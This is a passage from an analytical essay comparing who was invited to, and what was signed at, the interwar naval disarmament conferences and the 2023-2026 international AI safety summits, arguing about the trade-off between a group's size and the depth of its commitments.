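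Willoughby, a technical expert for the Chinese delegation, believed that China would not have come except as an equal. However, equality did not give China control over every decision about its territory. The other powers were unwilling to take up Shantung in the conference, so China and Japan negotiated it in separate talks. The other eight powers adopted their own resolution on the Chinese Eastern Railway, which crossed Manchuria, in addition to one that China approved.

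### The states left out

The hosts of the Washington conference did not invite Germany, which had been a great naval power until 1918. According to Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, the hosts believed that the Treaty of Versailles had already dealt with German disarmament. Versailles allowed Germany six old battleships and no submarines. Germany had also lost its Pacific islands and its leased territory in China, so it had a weak claim to join the Far Eastern talks.

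Russia had a stronger claim. It had a long Pacific coast, and Hughes had put Russia's territorial integrity on his own list of topics. The Soviet foreign minister, Georgy Chicherin, protested on 19 July in a note that the State Department published as *The Peoples Commissar for Foreign Affairs of the Russian Socialist Federated Soviet*. He argued that other governments had no right to speak for Russia. He also argued that, because they were prepared to let a future Russian government accede to their decisions, they were excluding the current rulers rather than the country. Russia, he wrote, would not recognise decisions made without it and would keep "complete freedom of action".

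Chicherin said he would welcome disarmament but doubted that anyone could guarantee it. He protested again on 2 November, in a note that Mark Bristol forwarded in *The High Commissioner at Constantinople (Bristol) to the Secretary of State*. Chicherin complained that the powers had ignored his first note. He rejected their offer to look after Russia's interests, since the same governments had blockaded the country and armed its enemies in the civil war. He also predicted that people would suspect the conference of making secret agreements against Russia, whatever it published.

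The Far Eastern Republic was a state in eastern Siberia that the Bolsheviks had helped set up in 1920 as a buffer against Japan, whose troops were still in the region. When the United States announced that it had refused the republic's request for a seat, it promised that the conference would not violate Russian rights. The American delegation raised Siberia in Washington and, according to Willoughby, presented "a severe indictment" of Japan's policies. The republic therefore had a great power's sympathy on one important question, but it could not present its own case.

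The United States recognised neither the Soviet government nor the Far Eastern Republic. In China, it invited only the Peking government, although a rival government at Canton also asked for representation. To get a seat, a government therefore needed both interests in the region and the host's acceptance that it spoke for its country.

Spain raises a different problem, because everyone recognised its government and it owned modern battleships. An American official told the Spanish that invitations were limited to the four Principal Allied Powers, basing the refusal on Spain's place outside the wartime alliance rather than the size of its fleet. Belgium, an ally but not a principal one, received a similar answer about armaments, but the State Department said it might join the Far Eastern talks.

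### One delegation for the British Empire

The self-governing dominions of Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and Newfoundland received no separate invitations. Papers Past's *Disarmament*, a news report from August 1921, says the United States wanted as few participants as possible and expected any dominion delegates to come as part of the British delegation. Later that month, however, the State Department argued for delegations large enough to include the dominions.

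Willoughby lists seven delegates for the British Empire: three from Britain and one each from Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India. South Africa and Newfoundland had none. Salmond argued from this list that the dominions had not come as separate states. In the National Library of New Zealand text of his report, he notes that India had a delegate without being self-governing, unlike Newfoundland, which was left out. When the conference needed unanimous consent, Arthur Balfour, who led the delegation, answered yes or no for the whole empire. Salmond thought the treaty would have bound the empire even if a dominion's delegate had refused to sign.

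Salmond's view suited New Zealand, whose government did not want a separate international status. Its prime minister, William Massey, told parliament in 1922 that he had refused to join any protest about the missing invitations, according to Papers Past's *Dominion Status*. His refusal suggests that other dominions cared more about the question. For the other great powers, a single British answer meant fewer possible vetoes and kept the empire from gaining extra influence through its dominions.

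### Testing the two rules

The invitations suggest that a state needed a large fleet to negotiate on ships and interests in the Far East to negotiate on that region. Each rule fits most of the invitations, but not all of them.

The first rule depends on what counts as large. In 1921 Brazil and Argentina each had two modern battleships, Chile had one, and China had none. If owning any capital ship had been enough, the three South American states and Spain should have been invited. The hosts must have required a fleet large enough to affect the race among the great powers, and five ships divided among three rival navies were too few to do that. All five had also been built in British and American shipyards, so limits on the great powers' shipbuilding could restrict what other countries were able to buy. Leaving the South American states out reduced the treaty's coverage only slightly, although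 it left the naval rivalry among them untouched.

Chile also fits the second rule poorly. It had a very long Pacific coast as well as a battleship, but it was on neither list. In practice, "Pacific" questions were about East Asia, and mostly China, so a Pacific coast did not give a state a claim to take part in discussing them. Willoughby reports that all the conference's political work on the region concerned Chinese affairs, apart from part of one session on Siberia.

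China was on the second list as the country under discussion, but it wanted the same treatment as the others. In July the Chinese had said they would prefer one conference covering both disarmament and the Pacific. A week before the opening, their minister in Washington asked Hughes to make no distinction among the invited powers. The distinction remained, and China could not take part in negotiations on the great powers' fleets. The great powers could still discuss China's army in the Far Eastern talks, and Willoughby's appendices include a resolution on reducing China's military forces.

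### The list after Washington

The later conferences dealt with ships, not the Far East, so they had no second list of invitees. In 1924, naval experts met in Rome under the League of Nations to consider extending the Washington limits to other navies, but they reached no agreement.

France and Italy declined President Calvin Coolidge's invitation to the 1927 naval conference at Geneva. The U.S. Naval Institute's *3 February to 3 March*, a chronicle of events in early 1927, reports that he proposed extending the Washington ratios of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan to their other ships. To make the invitation easier for France and Italy to accept, he left their ratios open to discussion. France replied on 15 February that a separate naval conference would "risk compromising the success of the work already begun" at Geneva, where a League commission was preparing a general disarmament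 conference. France belonged to the exclusive group but was appealing to a more inclusive forum. It may have sincerely preferred that forum, but the argument was also convenient for a government that disliked the ratios it had accepted in Washington.

All five powers came to London in 1930. They returned in December 1935, although Japan had given notice a year earlier that it was abandoning the existing limits. Japan left the conference in January 1936 after the others refused it equality with the two largest navies. Italy stayed longer but did not sign the treaty in March 1936. Somogyi and Blanton list the signatories as the United States, Britain, the Commonwealth and France. By then the dominions had gained the legal independence that Salmond said in 1921 that they lacked.

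Germany's absence was harder to justify in 1935 than it had been at Washington. Germany was rebuilding its fleet, and in June 1935 Britain had signed a naval agreement with it that set aside the naval limits of Versailles. But the second London conference still consisted of the five powers that had signed the Washington treaty. States had first been invited in 1921 because they had great fleets, but by 1935 they were invited because they belonged to the earlier treaties. Britain dealt with Germany, and later with the Soviet Union, through bilateral agreements.

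## Did the smaller naval groups agree to stronger terms?

The Washington Conference produced treaties among four, five and nine states in less than three months, with the same host and mostly the same delegates, which makes it possible to compare groups of different sizes. The most demanding treaty was one of the two with five signatories. If small groups agree on stronger terms, the treaty among four should have demanded the most and the treaty among nine the least.

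| Treaty | Signatories | Main promise | Accession clause | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-Power Treaty | United States, British Empire, Japan, France | Respect each other's Pacific islands and confer over disputes | No | August 1923 |
| Five-Power Treaty | The same four and Italy | Limit and scrap capital ships | No | August 1923 |
| Submarine and gas treaty | The same five | Keep submarines from attacking merchant shipping, and use no poison gas | Yes | Never |
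| Nine-Power Treaty | The same five, China, Belgium, the Netherlands, Portugal | Respect China's independence and seek no exclusive privileges there | Yes | August 1925 |

### What the five gave up and the four did not

The Five-Power Treaty set tonnage limits and named the ships to be scrapped. The figures below cover the first round of scrapping and come from the official British edition, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924).

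| State | Ceiling on capital ships (tons) | Completed ships to scrap | Ships under construction or planned to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 13 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 20 | 4 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 10 | 14 |
| France | 175,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 0 | 0 |

The ceilings were in the ratio 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and aircraft carriers had separate ceilings. The treaty also imposed a building holiday, under which no signatory could start a capital ship until November 1931, with a few exceptions. Owners had six months to disable the ships on the scrapping list and eighteen months to finish scrapping them.

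These terms were less severe than the number of ships suggests. The completed American ships on the list were 13 to 20 years old, and the treaty treated a capital ship as due for replacement at 20. Britain gave up younger ships, two of them seven years old. For the United States and Japan, the larger sacrifice was the unfinished ships, which would have been more powerful than almost anything afloat.

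France and Italy gave up much less than the other three powers. The clause on immediate scrapping did not apply to them, and the building holiday still let each of them start 35,000 tons of new ships in 1927 and again in 1929. France did not begin its first new battleship until December 1932, and Italy not until 1934, so for most of the treaty's life the limits probably had little effect on what either country built. The Five-Power Treaty was mainly a bargain among three states, with two others accepting lighter terms. This supports Gilligan's point that adding a member need not weaken the terms for everyone if obligations can differ.

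The group of four accepted much less in the Four-Power Treaty. They agreed to respect one another's rights in their Pacific islands, to hold a joint conference if diplomacy failed to settle a dispute, and to consult if another power threatened those rights. None of them had to give up a ship or a base. When the United States ratified, it added that the treaty contained "no commitment to armed force, no alliance, no obligation to join in any defence".

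The treaty's most important effect was to end the alliance between Britain and Japan. An encyclopedia entry, *Four-Power Treaty*, describes the treaty as a substitute for the alliance and a necessary preliminary to the conference's other agreements. The entry dates the end of the alliance to 1921, but under the treaty's fourth article the alliance lasted until the four powers ratified in August 1923. Ending the alliance was a real concession, but it replaced the two countries' military duties to each other with a weaker promise to consult.

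The nine powers arguably promised more than the four. In The World and Japan Database's text of the *Treaty Between The Nine Powers Concerning China* (1922), the eight foreign powers agreed to respect China's sovereignty and to stop seeking monopolies or spheres of influence there. China promised not to discriminate among foreign users of its railways. But the treaty had no means of enforcement. If a question arose about applying it, the treaty required "full and frank communication" between the powers concerned, almost the same wording as in the Four-Power Treaty.

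Much of the difference comes from what the treaties covered. Governments can count battleships, and the three largest naval powers wanted to save money on them. Respect for another country's rights is much harder to measure, and a promise to defend those rights would have amounted to an alliance, which the US Senate was unlikely to approve. The United States belonged to all the groups, so the group of four, like the group of nine, included the member least willing to make a military commitment.

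The Nine-Power Treaty took three and a half years to enter into force, compared with eighteen months for the Five-Power Treaty. Requiring more ratifications creates more chances for delay. However, much of the delay came from France, which also belonged to the smaller groups and was in dispute with China over whether China should pay an indemnity in gold.

### The same three powers in 1927 and 1930

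The Five-Power Treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and the navies soon began building cruisers of the maximum 10,000 tons. The United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva in June 1927 to close this gap. They failed to agree, although they were the smallest group at any of the naval conferences.

Britain wanted about 70 cruisers, most of them fairly small, to protect its trade routes. The United States had fewer overseas bases and wanted large cruisers that could travel long distances. It also wanted equality with Britain at a low total tonnage. That total would have left Britain with too few ships, and the Americans would have had to build a great deal to match the total Britain wanted. The conference broke up in August.

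Less than three years later, the same three powers agreed in London. By then Herbert Hoover was US president and Ramsay MacDonald was British prime minister, and both wanted an agreement. Their governments negotiated for months before the conference opened, and Britain reduced its requirement from 70 cruisers to 50. The number of states was the same at both conferences, so it cannot explain why one failed and the other succeeded.

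Part III of the 1930 treaty extended tonnage limits to all the main classes of smaller warship:

| Class | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

France and Italy signed the treaty but stayed out of Part III. The rest of the treaty also required less of them than of Britain, the United States and Japan, as the copy in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows. All five agreed not to start any replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, but France and Italy kept the right to build the tonnage they had been entitled to start in 1927 and 1929. Britain also agreed to dispose of five capital ships, the United States three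 and Japan one. Each of the three could keep one of its ships, partly disarmed, for training.

All five accepted a general limit of 2,000 tons for submarines. Each could have three boats of up to 2,800 tons, and one of France's three could be a 2,880-ton boat it had already launched.

UK Parliament's *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, a record of signatures and ratifications, shows that Britain, the United States and Japan ratified the treaty on 27 October 1930. France and Italy never did. The treaty therefore had five signatories but only three parties, counting the British Empire as one.

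The 1930 London Naval Treaty is the best evidence from the naval period that a smaller group can agree on more. Italy demanded equality with France, France refused, and Britain, the United States and Japan could limit their cruisers only by leaving that dispute out of Part III of the treaty. But the obstacle was a dispute between two particular countries. In early 1931 Britain tried to settle it in talks with just France and Italy, but the resulting deal collapsed within months, so a group of three that included both rivals did no better than the group of five.

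Limiting more classes of ship does not always mean more restraint. Eden Camp's *The London Naval Conference*, a short history by a British museum, notes that some limits were higher than the powers' existing strength, and that the United States then started building cruisers to fill its quota. In that class, the treaty gave the Americans a total to build up to instead of requiring cuts. It restrained Japan more, because the Japanese navy wanted more large cruisers than the treaty allowed.

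### Three signatories and no totals

The treaty of March 1936 had only three signatories at first, counting the British Empire as one, but it was much weaker than the treaties of 1922 and 1930. It no longer limited the total size of any fleet. Under the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (text from NavWeaps), the parties agreed not to acquire ships "exceeding the limitations as to displacement or armament" for each class, and to tell one another about new ships before building them.

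The limit for a capital ship remained 35,000 tons, and the maximum gun size fell from 16 inches to 14. But the lower gun limit depended on Japan and Italy agreeing to it, and they had signed the Washington treaty but not this one. The copy of the treaty published by the National Library of New Zealand includes a proviso in case any Washington signatory did not agree to the gun limit. Japan refused, and the limit returned to 16 inches in April 1937.

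Japan then declined to disclose its battleship plans, and in June 1938 the three parties raised the maximum size to 45,000 tons. By then Japan was building two battleships of more than 60,000 tons each. According to the final clauses in the National Library of New Zealand copy, the treaty was to last until the end of 1942, with a conference on a new treaty in 1941. The parties suspended it when war began in 1939.

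With Japan outside the treaty, the remaining powers could not safely limit their fleet totals, even if they agreed among themselves. A small group can accept deep limits only if it includes the states whose weapons its members fear. The weaker terms did attract other states. Britain made similar agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union in 1937, and Italy joined the treaty itself in 1938. This fits the trade-off between depth and participation, though the added participation achieved less because the terms were weaker.

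### Submarine rules for five states and for fifty

Submarine warfare offers a closer comparison, because a small group and then a large one considered nearly the same rules. The five-power *Treaty relating to the Use of Submarines and Noxious Gases in Warfare* (1922), as published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), required a warship to order a merchant vessel to stop for a search before seizing it. The warship could attack only if the vessel refused, and had to make the crew and passengers safe before sinking it.

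Under the 1922 text, any country that caught a submariner who had broken these rules could also try him as if for piracy, even if he had been obeying orders. The five agreed among themselves not to use submarines against merchant shipping at all, because they considered it practically impossible to do so without breaking the rules. A separate article banned poison gas.

None of this took effect, because the treaty required all five signatories to ratify it and France never did. Britain ratified it on 4 August 1922, according to UK Parliament's *Treaty concerning the Protection of neutrals and non-combatants in naval warfare*. *Primary Documents*, a page on the later Geneva Protocol, records that the US Senate approved it without a dissenting vote. Time reported that the French government asked its parliament for power to ratify. The note in lagen.nu's *Washington Treaty on Submarines and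 Noxious Gases, 1922* attributes the failure to doubts about the submarine provisions. Submarines were a relatively cheap weapon for France, whose battleship quota was a third of Britain's.

One refusal among five states was enough to stop the 1922 treaty from taking effect. If the treaty had needed only four ratifications, France alone could not have stopped it. One refusal could also stop a treaty among fifty states if every state had to agree, and a refusal is more likely in a larger group.

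A larger conference revived the ban on gas. In 1925 many more states met at Geneva to discuss the arms trade, and France itself suggested a protocol against using poison gas, according to *Primary Documents*. The Geneva Protocol entered into force in 1928. France had ratified it by then, but the United States, which had pressed for the ban, did not ratify until 1975. The larger forum succeeded partly because it dealt with gas separately from submarines, so a government could accept one ban without the other.

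The submarine rules took longer. Part IV of the 1930 treaty again required submarines to follow the rules of search and to protect crews and passengers, but it left out the piracy clause and the ban on using submarines against merchant ships. France and Italy had not ratified that treaty either. In November 1936 they signed a separate protocol with the other signatories that restated the 1930 rules and invited every other state to accept them. By the outbreak of war in 1939, nearly fifty states had accepted them, including Germany and the Soviet Union.

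The text became weaker as membership grew, which is what the trade-off predicts. But the stronger version had not bound anyone, so the alternative to weak rules was no rules.

The rules failed in the Second World War. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. After the war, the judges at Nuremberg found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the protocol, but they did not base his sentence on those violations because of similar British and American practice. Germany, Britain and the United States were all major naval powers that would have belonged to even a very small group, so the protocol's wide membership does not explain why it failed.

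Before the war, a smaller group had enforced the rules with some success. In 1937, during the Spanish Civil War, Italian submarines secretly attacked merchant ships in the Mediterranean. Nine states met at Nyon, Switzerland, and agreed on naval patrols with orders to counter-attack any submarine that broke the rules. Britain and France supplied most of the ships, and the attacks largely stopped.

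### The World Disarmament Conference

The widest interwar attempt to limit arms opened at Geneva in February 1932. About sixty states took part, including the United States and the Soviet Union, which were not members of the League of Nations. The conference covered armies and air forces as well as navies and produced no treaty.

The conference's main dispute was between France and Germany. Germany wanted equal rights, meaning that other countries should disarm to the level imposed on it at Versailles or it should be free to rearm. France would not reduce its army without firmer security guarantees. Hoover proposed cutting armies by about a third and abolishing tanks and bombers. In July 1932 the conference adopted a resolution of general principles. Germany and the Soviet Union voted against it, and Germany then stayed away.

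In December 1932 the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Germany agreed in separate talks that Germany should have equal rights "in a system which would provide security for all nations". The agreement brought Germany back to the conference but did not settle how to provide that security. MacDonald presented a full draft treaty in March 1933, with figures for the size of each European army. By then Adolf Hitler was chancellor, and in October he withdrew Germany from both the conference and the League. The conference continued without result until mid-1934.

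Having sixty delegations slowed the conference, but there is no good reason to think it prevented a settlement. Any agreement on European armies needed both France and Germany, and when five powers negotiated without the other fifty-five states, they managed only a formula that postponed the disagreement. Negotiators at a smaller conference might have discovered sooner that no settlement was available.

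The comparison with Washington is also unequal. Hughes could propose a ratio for a single type of ship that took years to build and was very hard to hide. The delegates at Geneva had to compare conscripts with professional soldiers, and civil aircraft with bombers.

### What narrow membership cost

France and Italy had not accepted limits on their smaller warships, so the 1930 treaty included an escalator clause, Article 21, to protect the three parties to Part III. A party that felt threatened could exceed its limits without the others' permission, but it had to notify them of the increase it needed and give its reasons. Each of the others could then make a proportionate increase in the same class.

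Suppose France built destroyers and Britain responded by raising its own limit by 10%, or 15,000 tons. The United States could then add 15,000 tons and Japan 10,550. One outside country's building programme could therefore allow three others to build more than 40,000 tons of new ships between them, even though two of them might not feel threatened by France.

Britain used the clause in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The treaty had only months left to run by then, so this did little damage to the limits. Without the clause, Britain might not have accepted Part III.

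The ratios caused resentment even among the states that had accepted them. The protocol printed by His Majesty's Stationery Office records France's objections when it ratified the Five-Power Treaty in August 1923. Its representative declared that the ratios did not express the relative importance of the powers' maritime interests and could not apply to other classes of ship. France had a large overseas empire and coasts on both the Atlantic and the Mediterranean, but its quota was the same as Italy's. The declaration foreshadowed France's refusal to attend the 1927 conference.

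Japan's resentment had more serious consequences. Its navy had calculated that it needed 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, according to 1914-1918-online, and Hughes offered 60%. The chief Japanese delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the lower figure in exchange for the ban on new fortifications in the Pacific islands. In capital ships, the difference between 60% and 70% was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the maximum size.

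The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes how a faction around Admiral Katō Kanji demanded a better ratio for Japan or full equality. The 1930 treaty gave Japan nearly 70% of the American total in smaller warships, but only 60% in large cruisers. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had accepted the treaty, and Hamaguchi died the following year. The Washington treaty ended for all five parties if any one of them gave notice, so its limits expired at the end of 1936 after Japan gave notice in December 1934.

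The museum quotes the historian Sadao Asada, who called the conference "an important signpost on the road to the Pacific War". The treaty gave the Japanese navy a visible grievance, but the museum also blames the Depression and the rise of the military in Japanese politics. A wider conference would not have removed the grievance unless it had also changed the 60% ratio.

China belonged to the group of nine but had little control over the result. The treaty limited new foreign privileges without abolishing the old ones, such as foreign courts on Chinese soil. China also had no veto over who joined later. The accession clause required the United States to invite every state that the signatories recognised and that had treaty relations with China. In 1925 the Americans invited twelve states, and China objected to six.

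In the U.S. State Department's *The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs to the American Minister in China*, the Chinese argued that the treaty was meant to correct older treaties that violated China's sovereignty, and that it did not concern a country such as Germany, whose present treaty with China was equal. U.S. Secretary of State Frank Kellogg refused to withdraw the invitations. He replied, in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chinese Minister (Sze)*, that China had itself suggested the treaty and could only benefit if more countries promised to respect its independence.

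Kellogg's reading was closer to the wording of the clause, which mentions treaty relations, not special privileges. But the Chinese had reason to worry that new members would gain a say in how the powers applied principles to China. The accession clause made the treaty more inclusive against the wishes of China, the country the treaty was supposed to protect.

The Nine-Power Treaty's promises did not become stronger as more countries joined. Sweden had joined by the end of 1925, according to a note published by the Swedish Government, and several others followed. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the United States protested that Japan had violated the treaty but took no military or economic action. In 1937, with Japan and China at full-scale war, a conference under the treaty met in Brussels. Japan refused to attend, and the countries that did attend issued a declaration but imposed no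 sanctions.

### Group size or political will?

Some accounts treat the small number of decisive states as central to the success of 1922. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online calls a treaty the only rational choice for the three main naval powers. But that claim depends on conditions within the three countries, which other historians consider more important than the number of states.

The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* emphasises money and domestic politics. Japan's naval budget rose from about 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of national spending. Its economy shrank by an estimated 8% or more in 1921, and Britain's shrank by 9.7%. British newspapers that usually supported the navy demanded cuts. Lloyd George had wanted to keep British naval superiority, but he feared the cost of a race against a much richer country. Both governments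 therefore had strong reasons to accept limits before Hughes proposed any.

A graduate paper on the website Global Maritime History surveys older work by historians who differ widely on what the treaty changed. Robert Van Meter traced the conference to American economic troubles, because a stable and prosperous Europe would buy more American exports. Corelli Barnett blamed "romantic internationalists" and weak British diplomacy for a permanent loss of naval superiority. Stephen Roskill also saw a loss of British sea power, but noted that the treaty left its members considerable freedom in designing ships. John Ferris argued that without the treaty, foreign building would have reduced the Royal Navy at about the same rate.

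Barnett's view implies that the treaty was deep for Britain, because better negotiators could have kept more. Ferris's view implies that Britain gave up relative strength it was going to lose anyway. If Ferris is right, the small group at Washington mainly made a weaker position cheaper for Britain to reach, rather than persuading Britain to accept one.

Political will fits the reversal between 1927 and 1930 better than group size does. It also fits the collapse after 1934, when Japan's government no longer wanted naval limits under the terms available. But political will alone does not explain why the three powers agreed on cruisers in 1930 while France and Italy did not. All five governments faced pressure to save money, and the three succeeded partly because they did not have to settle the Franco-Italian dispute first.

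## Who was invited to the AI summits, and what did they sign?

Four AI summits took place between November 2023 and February 2026, each in a different country. They produced five main government texts, because leaders and ministers adopted separate ones in Seoul. The EU joined all five, none of which is legally binding.

| Text | Date | States | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
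| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement | Feb 2025 | 58 | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration | Feb 2026 | 86 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the first and last texts have the signatures of both the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power.

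### The dispute over inviting China

When Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced the first summit in June 2023, his office described it as a meeting of "like-minded" countries. The phrase suggested a group of allies and left it unclear whether China would be invited. In September the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that Britain had invited China. He argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading countries in the field.

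In late October Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that the Chinese government saw AI as a tool of state control, and that nobody could expect it to abide by whatever the summit agreed. In a speech the same week, Sunak acknowledged that some people wanted China left out, but said a serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve every leading AI power.

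Truss's point about compliance would have been stronger if the summit had been drafting a treaty, but the Bletchley text set no limits for China to break. Her point about China's aims raises a more practical difficulty, because governments have good reason not to share in front of a military rival what they know about how a model could help someone build a weapon.

Cleverly and Sunak were arguing about which developers the rules would cover. If rules apply to American and British developers but not to Chinese ones, those companies will complain that they are falling behind, and a dangerous Chinese model could still do harm abroad. Whether rules would fail without China depends on their purpose. A limit on how fast companies develop new models would be hard to sustain if Chinese rivals did not slow down too, but allies could agree on testing methods and apply them to their own companies.

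Britain used two guest lists, as the United States had in 1921. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke on the first day, and China joined the declaration. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said beforehand that some sessions were for like-minded countries and might not be appropriate for China. On the second day, governments and companies met without China to discuss safety testing and agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models before and after release. This agreement was more concrete than anything in the declaration. That difference fits the trade-off between depth and participation, but Britain had also chosen the second group because it seemed likely to cooperate.

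The "like-minded" rule does not explain the rest of the list. Only six of the EU's 27 members appear in the declaration: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The other 21 had to rely on the EU's delegation, much as South Africa and Newfoundland had relied on the British Empire's at Washington. Britain also invited Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, the only African states on the list, and Chile and Brazil from South America. None of these five had a leading AI developer, so Britain evidently wanted regional spread as well as AI capability. Leaving out most of the EU only slightly reduced the declaration's coverage of frontier AI, though uninvited states complained.

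### What the 28 countries declared

The Bletchley Declaration is strongest in its description of the danger. In the UK government's copy, the signatories recognise a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through either deliberate misuse or developers' failure to control them. They are particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. China and the United States both accepted this wording.

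The duties are much lighter. Developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing and evaluation. The signatories encourage them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. Governments agree to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", so each country can write its own. They also agree to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024.

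A government could fulfil almost all of the declaration by continuing what it was already doing. The text contains no deadline except the next meeting, and it doesn't require any government to make a company test a model. Its depth was therefore low, even though it covered both leading AI powers. Truss feared that China would break its promises, and Sunak hoped that China would be part of a serious strategy, but both assumed a more demanding text.

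### Seoul: ten leaders and 27 ministers

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit. Leaders met by video on 21 May 2024, and ministers met in person the next day. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministerial statement.

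The ten were the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) together with Australia, Singapore and South Korea. All are named in the annex to the leaders' text, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The ministers of all ten also signed the longer statement, along with those of:

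- Chile and Mexico
- India, Indonesia and the Philippines
- Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda
- the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine
- New Zealand

China attended the AI Seoul Summit but signed neither the ministerial statement nor the leaders' text. The official copy of the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists every signatory in its opening sentence, and China is not among them. It is also absent from the annex to the leaders' text. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China was present at the ministerial meetings but not part of the agreement. It is unclear whether China refused to sign the ministerial statement or the hosts never expected it to. Brazil and Ireland, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration,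 are also missing from the ministerial statement. Mexico and New Zealand signed it but had not joined the Bletchley Declaration.

The two Seoul texts allow an unusually close comparison because all the smaller group's members also belonged to the larger one, and the texts came a day apart. According to the trade-off argument, the ten leaders should have agreed on more than the 27 ministers, but the ministers agreed on more about risk thresholds.

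The leaders' declaration sets no risk thresholds and contains no plan to set any. A risk threshold is a level of capability or danger at which developers or governments should treat a model differently. The declaration recognises the particular responsibility of frontier developers, notes commitments that companies made at the same summit, and supports the government institutes that study AI safety. The smaller group used political language more freely. In the UK government's copy, the leaders call for cooperation "to protect and promote democratic values", an aim that does not appear in the Bletchley Declaration and that China would have been unlikely to endorse.

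According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, the ministers promised to work together on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without measures to reduce them. Their examples, quoted in The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024), an Associated Press report, include models that could help "non-state actors" to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes this as the first such agreement between countries and says proposals will follow over the next few months.

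The ministerial statement was still shallow, because promising to develop a threshold is much easier than accepting one. But it was more specific than the leaders' text, probably because the two groups had different jobs. MLex notes that ministers were to concentrate on "actionable items" that would put the leaders' themes into practice. The same ten governments accepted the stronger wording the next day, so the leaders' declaration does not show the most they were willing to sign. Any comparison of texts has this problem, because a group's members may be willing to accept a good deal more than they sign.

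China's absence could have made the wording on thresholds easier to agree on than it would have been at Bletchley, but it cannot explain why the two Seoul texts differ, since China signed neither.

### Paris: refusals for opposite reasons

France broadened the subject of the third summit, which opened on 10 February 2025 as the AI Action Summit. Its statement covers access to AI, jobs, energy use, open models and market concentration as well as safety. The published text (AI Action Summit, 2025) mentions participants from more than 100 countries and lists as signatories the EU, the African Union Commission and 58 states, including all 27 EU members. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64 signatories, probably from a later list.

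China signed the Paris summit statement, but the United States and Britain did not (South Asia Times, *58 countries except US,UK sign Paris Summit statement for inclusive AI*, 2025). The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments. He did not go through the statement clause by clause, but it contained several things his government opposed elsewhere, including support for a UN dialogue on AI governance.

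A British government spokesman suggested that the statement demanded too little, almost the opposite of the American objection that it demanded too much. He said Britain agreed with much of the statement but found that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions of national security.

The simple version of the trade-off explains only refusals like the American one. Britain's explanation suggests that vague terms can also drive members away, but there are reasons to doubt it. Britain had a strong interest in good relations with the new US administration, although the government denied that it was following Washington. A year later the same British government endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less on global governance. If vagueness had been the decisive objection in Paris, Britain should have refused in New Delhi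 too.

Six of the 28 Bletchley countries did not sign the Paris statement: Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The statement had more than twice as many states as the Bletchley Declaration, but it applied to a much smaller part of the world's frontier AI because the loss of Britain and the United States far outweighed the thirty extra signatories.

### New Delhi: the United States and Britain return

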